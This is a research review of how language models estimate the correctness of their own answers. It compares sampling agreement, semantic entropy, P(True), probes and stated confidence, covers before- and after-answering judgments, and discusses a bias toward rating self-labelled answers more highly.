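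A low score is a good reason to withhold an answer, but it does not show that the model cannot retrieve the right one. A model that wrongly answers "Monroe" one time in five and a model that does so every time should both give that answer a score near 0. Asking again would probably help the first model and would not help the second, but the score does not distinguish them.

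## Does repeating an answer show that the model knows it?

Asking a model the same question several times shows whether its answers are consistent. They should agree if the model can retrieve the fact and vary if it is guessing.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one, so repeated attempts will nearly all match. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely because the name doesn't identify a particular person, so the attempts will differ and most will be wrong.

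### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure, sample agreement, takes the most common answer across repeated attempts as the final answer and the share of attempts that gave it as the confidence. This works for names and numbers, but two paragraphs almost never match word for word.

SelfCheckGPT handles longer text by checking one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes a response at temperature 0.
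2. It writes 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. For each sentence of the first response, a language model reads each of the 20 others and replies yes or no to whether it supports the sentence.
4. The sentence's score is the share of "no" replies.

A sentence that 15 of the 20 responses fail to support therefore scores 0.75, and a high score suggests that the model made the sentence up. Manakul and colleagues also tried comparisons that need less computation. One ignores meaning and finds the word in the sentence that appears least often across the responses.

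To test the method, they had GPT-3, then a leading model, write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers then ranked the sentences by score and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure is 100 for a perfect ranking, and a random ranking gets the percentage of sentences that are of the kind being looked for:

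| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 73 | 27 |
| Average token probability | 83 | 54 |
| Rarest word | 86 | 58 |
| Yes-or-no check against 20 responses | 93 | 67 |
| Yes-or-no check against the real Wikipedia paragraph | 94 | 73 |

GPT-3's own responses were almost as good a reference as the real article for finding inaccurate sentences. The task was fairly easy, though, because GPT-3 had invented some entire passages. When the researchers excluded those and looked only for seriously wrong sentences, the yes-or-no check scored 53, against 30 for a random ranking. Using 4 responses instead of 20 reduced the correlation between the method's scores for whole passages and the annotators' scores only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

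Short answers have a different problem, which is that a model can word the same answer in several ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by measuring the spread of meanings instead of wordings. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times.
2. A small language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other. A new answer needs comparing with only one member of each group.
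3. The probabilities of the answers in each group are added to give p(c), the probability of that meaning, and the entropy is:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The sum runs over the groups. It is 0 if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also used a simpler version for models whose probabilities are not available. In that version, p(c) is the share of answers in the group.

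Suppose a model is asked ten times who Della Street's employer is, and it answers Perry Mason six times, Sam Spade three times and Philip Marlowe once. Agreement is 0.6. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30 nats.

Now suppose that four of the six answers say "Perry Mason" and two say "the lawyer Perry Mason", and that the grouping step mistakes them for different answers. Agreement falls to 0.4 and the entropy rises to 1.28, although the model is no less sure than before. With an even split, Perry Mason would only tie with Sam Spade:

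| Sizes of the groups | Agreement | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 (two wordings of "Perry Mason" counted separately) | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 (the same, with an even split) | 0.3 | 1.31 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |

The last row has the same agreement as the first but a higher entropy, because the four minority answers all differ from one another. Agreement is calculated for each answer, so "Perry Mason" gets 0.6 and "Sam Spade" gets 0.3, while entropy is calculated for the whole question, so all ten attempts get 0.90. Entropy therefore cannot distinguish a right attempt from a wrong one at the same question, just as a question-only judgment cannot, even though calculating it requires ten answers.

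The method sometimes groups answers wrongly. Kuhn and colleagues checked the small model's decisions by hand and found that 92.7% were right on TriviaQA. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the method wrongly flagged a correct answer about when BSkyB's digital television service launched, because it had put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups.

Semantic entropy still did well on the models of its time. When a 30-billion-parameter model attempted each TriviaQA question ten times, its answers had an average of 1.89 different meanings on questions it got right and 3.89 on questions it got wrong. Semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for simply counting the meanings. The best temperature was 0.5, because the attempts hardly varied at lower temperatures and too many were wrong at higher ones.

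Farquhar and colleagues' larger test, published in *Nature*, covered 30 combinations of question set and model, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, and 0.687 for a classifier that used the model's activations. They noted that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might catch up with semantic entropy in very capable models.

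The method is meant only for errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that could easily change on another attempt. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it has learned a common misconception.

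### The same wrong answer every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that can't be caught by checking whether a model's answers agree. They called an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature 0 was wrong and 15 further answers at temperature 0.5 all meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that agreement cannot catch.

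The researchers then tested four types of detector on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built one test set in which all the errors were self-consistent and another in which none were, with equal numbers of errors in each. These are the AUROCs, averaged over four models and two sets of questions:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
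| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy went from the best of the detectors that need no training to slightly worse than chance on self-consistent errors. The researchers' selection nearly guarantees this, because an error qualified only if every answer agreed. Its entropy is therefore close to 0, while some right answers come with a few different ones and so have higher entropy. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because nothing in the selection forced them to fail. P(True) does not count answers, but it was also worse at detecting self-consistent errors. The probe did best, but it was trained on labeled examples of this kind of error. When the researchers trained it on trivia and tested it on science, or the reverse, its AUROC on self-consistent errors averaged 0.75.

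When a model makes a self-consistent error, asking again does not retrieve the right answer, at least at that temperature, and the answer may or may not be stored. The probe's results suggest that the activations often contain some sign that the answer is wrong, but, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, knowing that an answer is wrong does not guarantee knowing the right one. Tan and colleagues do not know what causes these errors, but they suggest misconceptions common in the training data or biases from later training.

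Self-consistency can also mislead someone choosing between models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models on medical concepts and found that the more self-consistent ones were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on medical tests. Consistency here meant applying a concept the same way across related prompts, not repeating an answer. Within a single model, however, being more consistent about one concept than another did not predict where the mistakes would occur.

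### A right answer that never appears

Agreement between repeated answers can also fail to reveal what a model has stored. On the Volvo B58 question, Gemma 2 9B has a 0.761 probability of answering "BMW", so about eight in ten attempts would give that same wrong answer. Someone relying on agreement would conclude that the answer was BMW, although the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how much a thousand attempts help a model to answer correctly. Their questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. They tried several ways of choosing one answer, with these average accuracies for the three models:

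| How the answer was chosen | Right |
|---|---|
| One attempt at temperature 0 | 21.2% |
| The most common of 1,000 answers | 22.0% |
| The one with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The same, with the right answer added if it was missing | 32.0% |
| A perfect judge choosing among the 1,000 answers | 44.3% |

Taking a majority vote over a thousand attempts raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, and for Gemma not at all. For more than half of the questions, no attempt was right, so no way of counting the answers could have helped. Adding the missing correct answers raised the probe's accuracy by about eight points. This gain measures knowledge that the models stored but almost never produced.

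In the last row, at least one attempt was right for 44.3% of the questions, but in about half of those cases the right answer was not the most common. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these successes were guesses, since a thousand attempts give a model many chances to be right by luck. A claim that a model can retrieve an answer should therefore specify how often the model must produce it. A model that gives the right answer three times in a thousand can retrieve it in a sense, but someone who asks once is unlikely to see it. Agreement measures how reliably the model gives an answer, which is more useful to a person who will ask only once.

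A model may also know an answer even if it gives different answers when asked repeatedly. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a question about a US senator that ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature 0. At a higher temperature it gave several wrong answers, so a check on agreement would have rejected the correct answer. They conclude that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for an answer to be true.

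### Changing the question or the model

Zhang and colleagues base their remedy on the observation that some errors depend on how a question is worded. When they asked a model "Is 3691 a prime number?", it repeatedly said no and gave 7 and 13 as divisors. But 3691 is prime, and when they asked whether its only factors were itself and one, the model said yes.

Their method, SAC3, prompts the model to write several questions equivalent to the original, checks that they are equivalent, and collects answers to each version. Because "no" to one question can mean the same as "yes" to another, SAC3 compares question-answer pairs instead of answers alone. It uses a model to judge whether each new pair means the same as the original pair, and the score is the share of pairs that do not. It also puts the original and reworded questions to a second model and adds the resulting disagreement scores to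 the first score.

SAC3 had AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.970 on two sets of yes-or-no questions. On two sets of open questions, its AUROCs were 0.880 and 0.772, which were 0.138 and 0.067 higher than those from checking whether repeated answers agree. The yes-or-no results probably overstate how well SAC3 works. In one of those sets, the question is whether a number is prime, and all 500 numbers are. The researchers wrote the wrong answers, and in every one the number is called not prime. A second model that called every number prime would get a perfect score on that set.

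Rewording a question can reveal a lot of disagreement that repeating it would miss. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) introduced a measure of a model's consistency across prompts and found over 50% inconsistency on test sets such as the medical Med-HALT. It also concluded that hallucination detection methods detect consistency, not correctness. Rewording makes the consistency test stricter, but a misconception that the model repeats under every wording will still pass.

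A second model can help with such misconceptions if it does not share them. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) explains in theory why this is so. Total uncertainty about an answer combines the uncertainty within a given model with the uncertainty about which model to believe. Semantic entropy measures only the first, however many times one asks the model.

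Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. Llama is five times larger and may have known many of the answers, so the low figure does not mean that two models of similar size would rarely share a misconception.

They used this finding to improve their probe. Instead of having a second model write its own answers, they gave it the question and the first model's answer to read, and trained another probe on the second model's activations. The final score is a weighted average of the two:

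score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose the weight λ using a separate set of questions. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86. When the probes were tested on a subject they weren't trained on, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83. This method only has to run the second model on one answer, whereas SAC3 and similar methods need many extra answers.

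The gain depends heavily on the second model. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a second model raised this to 0.836 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, 0.845 with a Llama of the same size, and 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The large Llama's probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on its own, so most of the improvement came from using a model with more knowledge. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the best weight was λ = 1, which leaves out the first model. Anyone who can run the larger model could also ask it the question directly.

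### Averaging P(True) over the answers

Another remedy keeps the repeated answers but weighs each one by how likely the model thinks it is to be right. It follows from the rule that averaging the answer-conditioned probability over a model's answers gives its success rate. Suppose that in the Della Street example the model gives a P(True) of 0.9 to Perry Mason, 0.2 to Sam Spade and 0.1 to Philip Marlowe. The average is:

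0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.61

This average is close to the agreement of 0.6, but the two can differ widely. If all ten answers were Sam Spade, agreement would be 1, while the average would be 0.2. Averaging could therefore catch a self-consistent error that agreement misses, if P(True) is low for the wrong answer. Tan and colleagues' results suggest this happens only some of the time, since P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.66 on such errors.

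The Volvo B58 question shows how averaging can fail. Gemma gave "BMW" a P(True) of 0.941. That answer alone contributes 0.761 × 0.941 ≈ 0.72 to the average, although the model's success rate is only about 0.01. Averaging smooths out accidental differences between wordings, such as 0.941 for "BMW" and 0.980 for "BMW Group", but it cannot correct the error when the model gives its own wrong answer a high P(True).

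### A comparison on newer models

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026), a small study, compared how consistently a model repeats an answer with the model's own judgments of that answer. The study gave 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and dropped one, on the origin of French fries, because its answer is disputed. Each model gave an answer and its confidence, then estimated in a second request the probability that the answer was true. It then answered the question three more times, and agreement was the share of those answers that matched the original.

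| Signal | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | DeepSeek Flash: Brier | Sonnet 5: AUROC | Sonnet 5: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.132 | 0.959 | 0.061 |
| Agreement | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.040 | 0.926 | 0.069 |

DeepSeek Flash got 9 of the 99 questions wrong and Sonnet 5 got 8 wrong. Forecasting each model's overall accuracy on every question would have given Brier scores of about 0.083 for DeepSeek and 0.074 for Sonnet, better than DeepSeek's P(True) and Sonnet's agreement did. DeepSeek's P(True) was too low, averaging 0.776 although 91% of its answers were right.

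Agreement had the lowest AUROC for both models, whereas in the *Nature* study semantic entropy, which also measures agreement, beat P(True). One reason is that all three extra answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The agreement measure was also weak. Three extra answers allow only four possible scores, so many right and wrong answers tie. The matching compared the text of the answers rather than their meaning, so it may have counted a different wording of the same answer as disagreement. Ten answers grouped by meaning might have done better.

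With so few errors, one or two answers can change an AUROC a lot, so the study cannot show whether stated confidence or P(True) is better, or whether adding agreement to stated confidence helps. The plausible range for the change in AUROC from adding agreement was −0.03 to +0.09 for DeepSeek and −0.09 to +0.06 for Sonnet. Meyer and colleagues did not try averaging P(True) over several answers.

They also found that errors in the automatic marking and the answer key affected the scores. The marking had rejected "Hazell" where the key said "James Hazell", and the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. Correcting such cases and dropping the disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%. They checked by hand only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers marked right would still count as right. With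 eight or nine errors per model, a few more could change the comparison.

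## Is the judgment after answering more accurate?

The effect of timing is easier to isolate when one model makes the same kind of judgment before and after answering the same questions. Comparing a strong question-only method with a weak answer-conditioned one, or the reverse, would confound that effect with the difference in quality between the methods.

### Yes-or-no verdicts in 2023

*Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind on five models and three sets of factual questions. Before answering, a model could give up on a question it thought it could not answer. After answering, it judged whether its answer was correct. The researchers also collected answers to the questions the model had given up on, so they could tell whether it was right to give up.

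They scored the two verdicts with different measures, but their figures are enough to put both on one scale. Let g be the share of questions that a model gave up on, a the share of all questions that it answered correctly, and r its accuracy on the questions it kept. An early verdict is right if the model gave up on a question it would have got wrong, or kept one that it got right, so:

share of early verdicts that were right = g − a + 2r(1 − g)

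On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, ChatGPT gave up on 57.4% of the questions. It got 33.4% of all the questions right, and 42.7% of those it kept. Its early verdicts were therefore right about 60% of the time (0.574 − 0.334 + 2 × 0.427 × 0.426). After it had answered, 43% of its verdicts were right. These are the percentages before and after answering for all five models:

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
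|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci003 | 48 → 45 | 67 → 70 | 48 → 44 |
| ChatGPT | 60 → 43 | 70 → 72 | 71 → 43 |
| GPT-4 | 47 → 39 | 75 → 77 | 65 → 46 |
| LLaMA2 | 23 → 47 | 52 → 58 | 33 → 55 |
| Mistral | 55 → 38 | 59 → 48 | 67 → 27 |

The paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures for Mistral on Natural Questions, but the earlier verdict is ahead in both.

The judgment made before answering was right more often in nine of the 15 comparisons, but this mostly reflects how often the models expected to fail. Before answering, ChatGPT gave up on 78% of the HotpotQA questions. After answering, it approved 67% of its answers, although only 21% were right. The questions were so hard that a model that always said "no" would have scored higher than every reported result on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The marking also counted against the later judgment, because answers had to match the reference wording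 exactly, so a model got no credit for approving a correct answer in different words.

A model's later judgment can become much more accurate when the model has something to check its answer against. When the researchers gave the models ten retrieved Wikipedia passages per question, Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, judged 46% of its Natural Questions answers correct, down from 73% without the passages. The accuracy of its later judgments rose from 45% to 71%, while the accuracy of its earlier judgments stayed at 48%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved less, and their later judgments were still slightly less accurate than their earlier ones.

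### Percentages from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6

A percentage is more informative than a yes or no, and AUROC does not depend on how optimistic a judge is overall. Kale asked two commercial models for percentages in three separate requests: one for confidence from the question alone, one for an answer with reasoning, and one for confidence in that answer. The questions were 750 from TriviaQA, 500 maths problems that users had posted on the Mathematics Stack Exchange website, and 400 logic puzzles. The results before and after answering were:

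| Model | Subject | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.567 → 0.606 | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.209 → 0.203 |
| | Maths | 0.719 → 0.751 | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.366 → 0.330 |
| | Logic | 0.679 → 0.690 | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.469 → 0.313 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.656 → 0.703 | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.119 → 0.114 |
| | Maths | 0.500 → 0.791 | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.231 → 0.140 |
| | Logic | 0.767 → 0.695 | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.316 → 0.456 |

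On trivia, the AUROC was higher after answering by 0.04 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Sonnet 4.6, and calibration hardly changed. Each AUROC has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05, so the intervals before and after overlap. The gains may still be real, because both judgments concern the same questions and a paired test would remove much of the noise, but Kale does not report one.

Sonnet 4.6's gain on maths is the only change in AUROC for which the intervals do not overlap. Much of that gain closed a gap with GPT-5.4, which already had an AUROC of 0.719 before answering, when Sonnet 4.6 was at chance. After answering, the two models had similar AUROCs.

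On the logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 ranked its answers about as well after answering as before, but its percentages came much closer to its accuracy. Its Brier score of 0.313 was still worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, got worse on all three measures, and the intervals for ECE and the Brier score do not overlap. Kale suggests that writing out a long chain of reasoning can make a model falsely certain.

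Kale capped the models' output at 450 tokens, which makes the maths and logic results harder to interpret because that is short for a worked solution to a difficult problem. A solution that stopped halfway would count as wrong, and the model could judge it wrong afterward just because the text was unfinished, which it had no way to anticipate before answering. Kale does not report how many solutions were cut off. The cap might have inflated the gain on maths, but it does not obviously explain why Sonnet 4.6 did worse on logic.

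### Local questions and made-up answers

Kale also tested both models in Marathi, a language of western India. Translating the three sets of questions changed the ECE by at most 0.051, and most of the changes were within the margin of error. The models did much worse on 201 new questions that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. One asks in which part of the city of Nashik a court stopped the felling of trees in 2022. On these local questions, before and after answering, the results were:

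| Model | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.521 → 0.579 | 0.421 → 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.558 → 0.616 | 0.378 → 0.255 |

Before answering, both models were little better than chance at predicting which questions they would get right. Answering raised both AUROCs by 0.058, only slightly more than on English trivia, but it also reduced the ECE by about a third, which it had not done on trivia. Answering therefore seems to have reduced the models' general overconfidence without helping them much to identify their errors. Kale cautions that the local questions differ from the translated ones in several ways, so their being local may not be the cause. The set also has only 201 questions, and the paper gives no intervals for it.

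Two annotators sorted 200 wrong responses into three types to see which errors the later judgment misses. In a knowledge gap, the model lacked the information or hedged between alternatives. In a hallucination, it confidently made up a fact or misused a theorem. In a reasoning failure, it reasoned badly from correct facts. The hallucinated responses had the highest average confidence, 0.837 before answering and 0.758 after, so seeing the made-up answer lowered confidence by only 0.08.

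The definitions partly explain this, since the annotators put hedged and confident answers in separate groups. The size of the change in confidence after answering did not distinguish the types of error. Reasoning failures had the lowest confidence, which suggests that the models' confidence partly reflected how hard those problems were.

### Open models and their activations

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, also by Kale, covers nine question sets, three each for facts, logic and maths. Its results for the same two commercial models don't count as a second test, because all but two of the figures match those in the other study to two decimal places, even though the question sets are supposed to differ. The exception that matters is Sonnet 4.6's ECE on logic, which improved after answering from 0.34 to 0.27 in this study but worsened from 0.34 to 0.47 in the other.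 The model's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70 in both. Neither paper explains the difference in ECE.

The study's new evidence comes from five open models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. Kale asked them for percentages before and after answering, and also trained probes on their activations at both points. The averages over the five models were:

| Subject | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Probe: AUROC |
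|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.33 → 0.27 | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.38 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.72 |
| Maths | 0.33 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 0.63 → 0.67 |

The AUROC of stated confidence rose for every model in every subject, by 0.02 to 0.08. Most of these gains are too small to be convincing on their own, but noise alone would be unlikely to make all 15 positive.

Probes did better than the models' stated confidence both before and after answering. Even a probe that read only the question beat the confidence stated after answering, clearly on facts and logic and barely on maths. How the judgment was obtained therefore mattered at least as much as when. The probes had an advantage over the models because Kale trained them on marked answers to the same kinds of question, so they could learn which questions in a set tend to be hard. Both the earlier and later probes had this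 training, though, and the later one still did better by 0.03 to 0.09.

### Do models learn from how a test went?

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, studied a different kind of judgment, an estimate of how many answers on a whole test are right. People and chatbots made one estimate after a short practice round with feedback and another after the test. They had not seen the test questions when they made the first estimate, so they had far more information for the second.

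The researchers ran three such tests. The first used 20 hand-drawn sketches, and participants had to guess what each one showed. The second had 22 trivia questions about whether a number was above or below a given value, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The third had 30 comparisons about an unnamed American university, for which the answers were not online. Between 110 and 164 people took each test, and each chatbot took it 30 or 100 times. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and actual number of right answers, before and after the test:

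| | Sketches (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

The chatbots' estimates got worse in six of the ten cases, better in three and stayed about the same in one. Gemini's estimate had the most room to improve on the sketches, because it recognised fewer than one in 20 on average, but the estimate rose from 10.0 correct beforehand to 14.4 afterwards. People's estimates of their sketch scores improved significantly, which led Cash and colleagues to conclude that people have a unique ability to learn about their own performance.

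The trivia test complicates that conclusion. People lowered their average estimate from 11.2 to 9.7, although they had got 11.5 right. Both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their real scores.

Even the improvements may not come from learning. Sonnet raised its estimate by about one question in each of its tests. This brought the estimate closer to its score on trivia but made it too high on the university questions. Haiku lowered its estimate both times, which helped because it had started too high. Gemini raised its estimate in all three tests, while people lowered theirs. A habit of raising or lowering the estimate after every test, however it went, would produce the same averages. A stronger test of learning would be whether a chatbot lowers its estimate more after a bad run than after a good one.

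These chatbots are now old. The newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from early 2025. Estimating a total is also harder in one way than judging a single answer, because the chatbot has to combine many uncertain results.

### Why mathematics might reveal more than recall

A model may have largely finished recalling a fact by the last word of the question, so a judgment made then can use most of the information available to a later one, and the answer itself adds little. If a model answers "BMW" to the Volvo B58 question, for example, nothing in its context would reveal the mistake.

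Maths problems usually take several steps to solve, so their difficulty may not be apparent until the model tries. The attempt leaves a record of contradictions, abandoned approaches and unlikely results. The answer may also be much easier to check than to find. In the earlier problem about parallel vectors, anyone with the answer −2 can confirm it by noticing that the second vector is the first multiplied by −1. Kale offers a similar explanation, that longer reasoning brings out information that the question alone does not provide.

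This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is less convincing. The main support is Sonnet 4.6's large gain. GPT-5.4 gained 0.03 on maths and 0.04 on trivia, and the open models gained less on maths than on facts, by both stated confidence and probes. Checking a solution may take nearly as much skill as producing it, so a weak model might get little from rereading its own work. The open models may also have found it relatively easy to judge before answering on these sets, since school-level word problems look quite different from competition problems.

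Logic puzzles are a useful contrast because they also take many steps. If a model misreads one clue at the start, its later deductions can still be consistent with each other, so it may judge its answer correct. The probes gained more on logic (0.09) than on any other subject, so the models' activations after answering did contain evidence about whether the answer was right, which their stated confidence mostly didn't reflect.

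### How large is the advantage?

Answering first raises the AUROC of stated confidence on factual questions by about 0.04 to 0.06. This holds for the two commercial models on English trivia, for the same models on local Marathi questions, and for the average of the five open models. In every hundred pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the later judgment would therefore rank the right answer higher in about four to six more pairs than the earlier one. On maths the gains are mostly 0.02 to 0.04, apart from Sonnet 4.6's, and on logic the changes range from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.05.

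Calibration usually improves too, but less reliably. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* They asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o for their confidence on a set of questions first and requested the answers separately. This significantly reduced overconfidence on MMLU and GPQA, two sets of academic questions, and made the models' confidence more sensitive to difficulty. Having an answer in view can therefore sometimes make a model's confidence less realistic. The result is not strong evidence that the earlier judgment is better at picking out errors, since lowering every confidence estimate would also reduce overconfidence.

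Imperfect marking probably makes the advantage on factual questions look smaller than it is. When Meyer and colleagues checked TriviaQA answers by hand, about three in ten of those that the automatic marking had rejected turned out to be right. If such answers get the same confidence as other right ones, then comparing them with right answers is a coin toss, and the measured AUROC is:

measured AUROC = (1 − m) × true AUROC + m × 0.5

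If a share m of the answers marked wrong are really right, any difference between two AUROCs shrinks by a factor of 1 − m. With m at 0.3, a true gain of 0.06 would appear as about 0.04. Kale also used automatic matching for the English trivia questions.

The design also understates the advantage because Kale's models gave one answer to each question at temperature 0, so every comparison was between answers to different questions. Only the later judgment can separate right from wrong attempts at the same question, and measuring that ability would require several sampled answers per question. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), which trained a small network to estimate the confidence of Qwen3 8B, found that estimates made after answering did better on the same responses, and gives this ability as one of the reasons.

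The evidence is still thin for a claim about language models in general. The same researcher wrote both of the 2026 studies that ask for percentage confidence before and after answering, and the studies share most of their figures for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The experiments with people found a larger difference, but in most of them people made the earlier judgment before seeing the problem. A language model has read the whole question before it makes a question-only judgment, so it has less to gain from answering.

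## Do models overrate answers because they are their own?

Seeing its answer gives a model more information than the question alone, but the model may then rate the answer too highly because the answer is its own. This own-answer bias could arise because the conversation shows that the model wrote the answer and the model gives it extra credit for that. It could also arise because the model judges the answer with the same mistaken knowledge that produced it, and so approves it even when nothing shows who wrote it.

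A researcher can test the effect of the label by giving a model the same answer twice and changing only who appears to have written it. Testing the effect of shared knowledge requires answers that different models wrote, all shown under the same label. If the label is the problem, changing it is an easy fix, but making up for a model's mistaken knowledge takes another model or a source of facts.

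### The same answer in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's. The assistant's turns normally contain the model's own replies, but a researcher can write anything there. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the study in which models' ratings of four exclusive options added up to far more than 100%, used this to present identical answers as the model's or as the user's. Six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters judged the answers by P(True), by a stated percentage, and by a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers between 0 and 1. The table gives the extra confidence, in percentage points, when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn:

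| Questions | P(True) | Stated percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, no options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, four options (GPT-5.2) | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The first four rows are averages over the open models, which differed a lot. On MMLU with four options, Llama 3.1 70B's percentages rose by only 1.5 points, while the values of the phrases Qwen3 30B chose rose by 46. P(True) was 15.8 points higher on each of the four options, which adds 63 points to a question's total and accounts for the difference between totals of about 135% and 198%. If models were mainly trying to agree with the user, the user's answers would have been rated higher.

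The researchers' remedy is to show the model its own answer as if the user had supplied it, then ask for its confidence. On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE from 0.29 to 0.19 for P(True), from 0.61 to 0.43 for percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for phrases. The ratings were still poor. Since one option in four is right, giving every option a confidence of 25% would produce a Brier score of 0.19. With the remedy, phrases scored slightly better than that, at 0.18, while P(True) scored 0.21 and percentages 0.35.

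The design of the MMLU experiment also limits what its result shows. The researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, so at least three were answers the model would not have chosen. The experiment therefore shows how models rate answers assigned to them, which may differ from how they rate answers they worked out. The wording of the prompts also differed, with "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

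### Answers the model really wrote

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, varied both the label and the real author, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One of their tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from software projects. The model wrote a patch, which is a change to the code, and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. The project's tests showed whether the patch worked. These are the AUROCs for patches that the model had written itself:

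| Where the model rated its patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, with the patch in the user's turn | 0.99 |
| In the same conversation, one turn later | 0.92 |
| In the same response as the patch | 0.89 |

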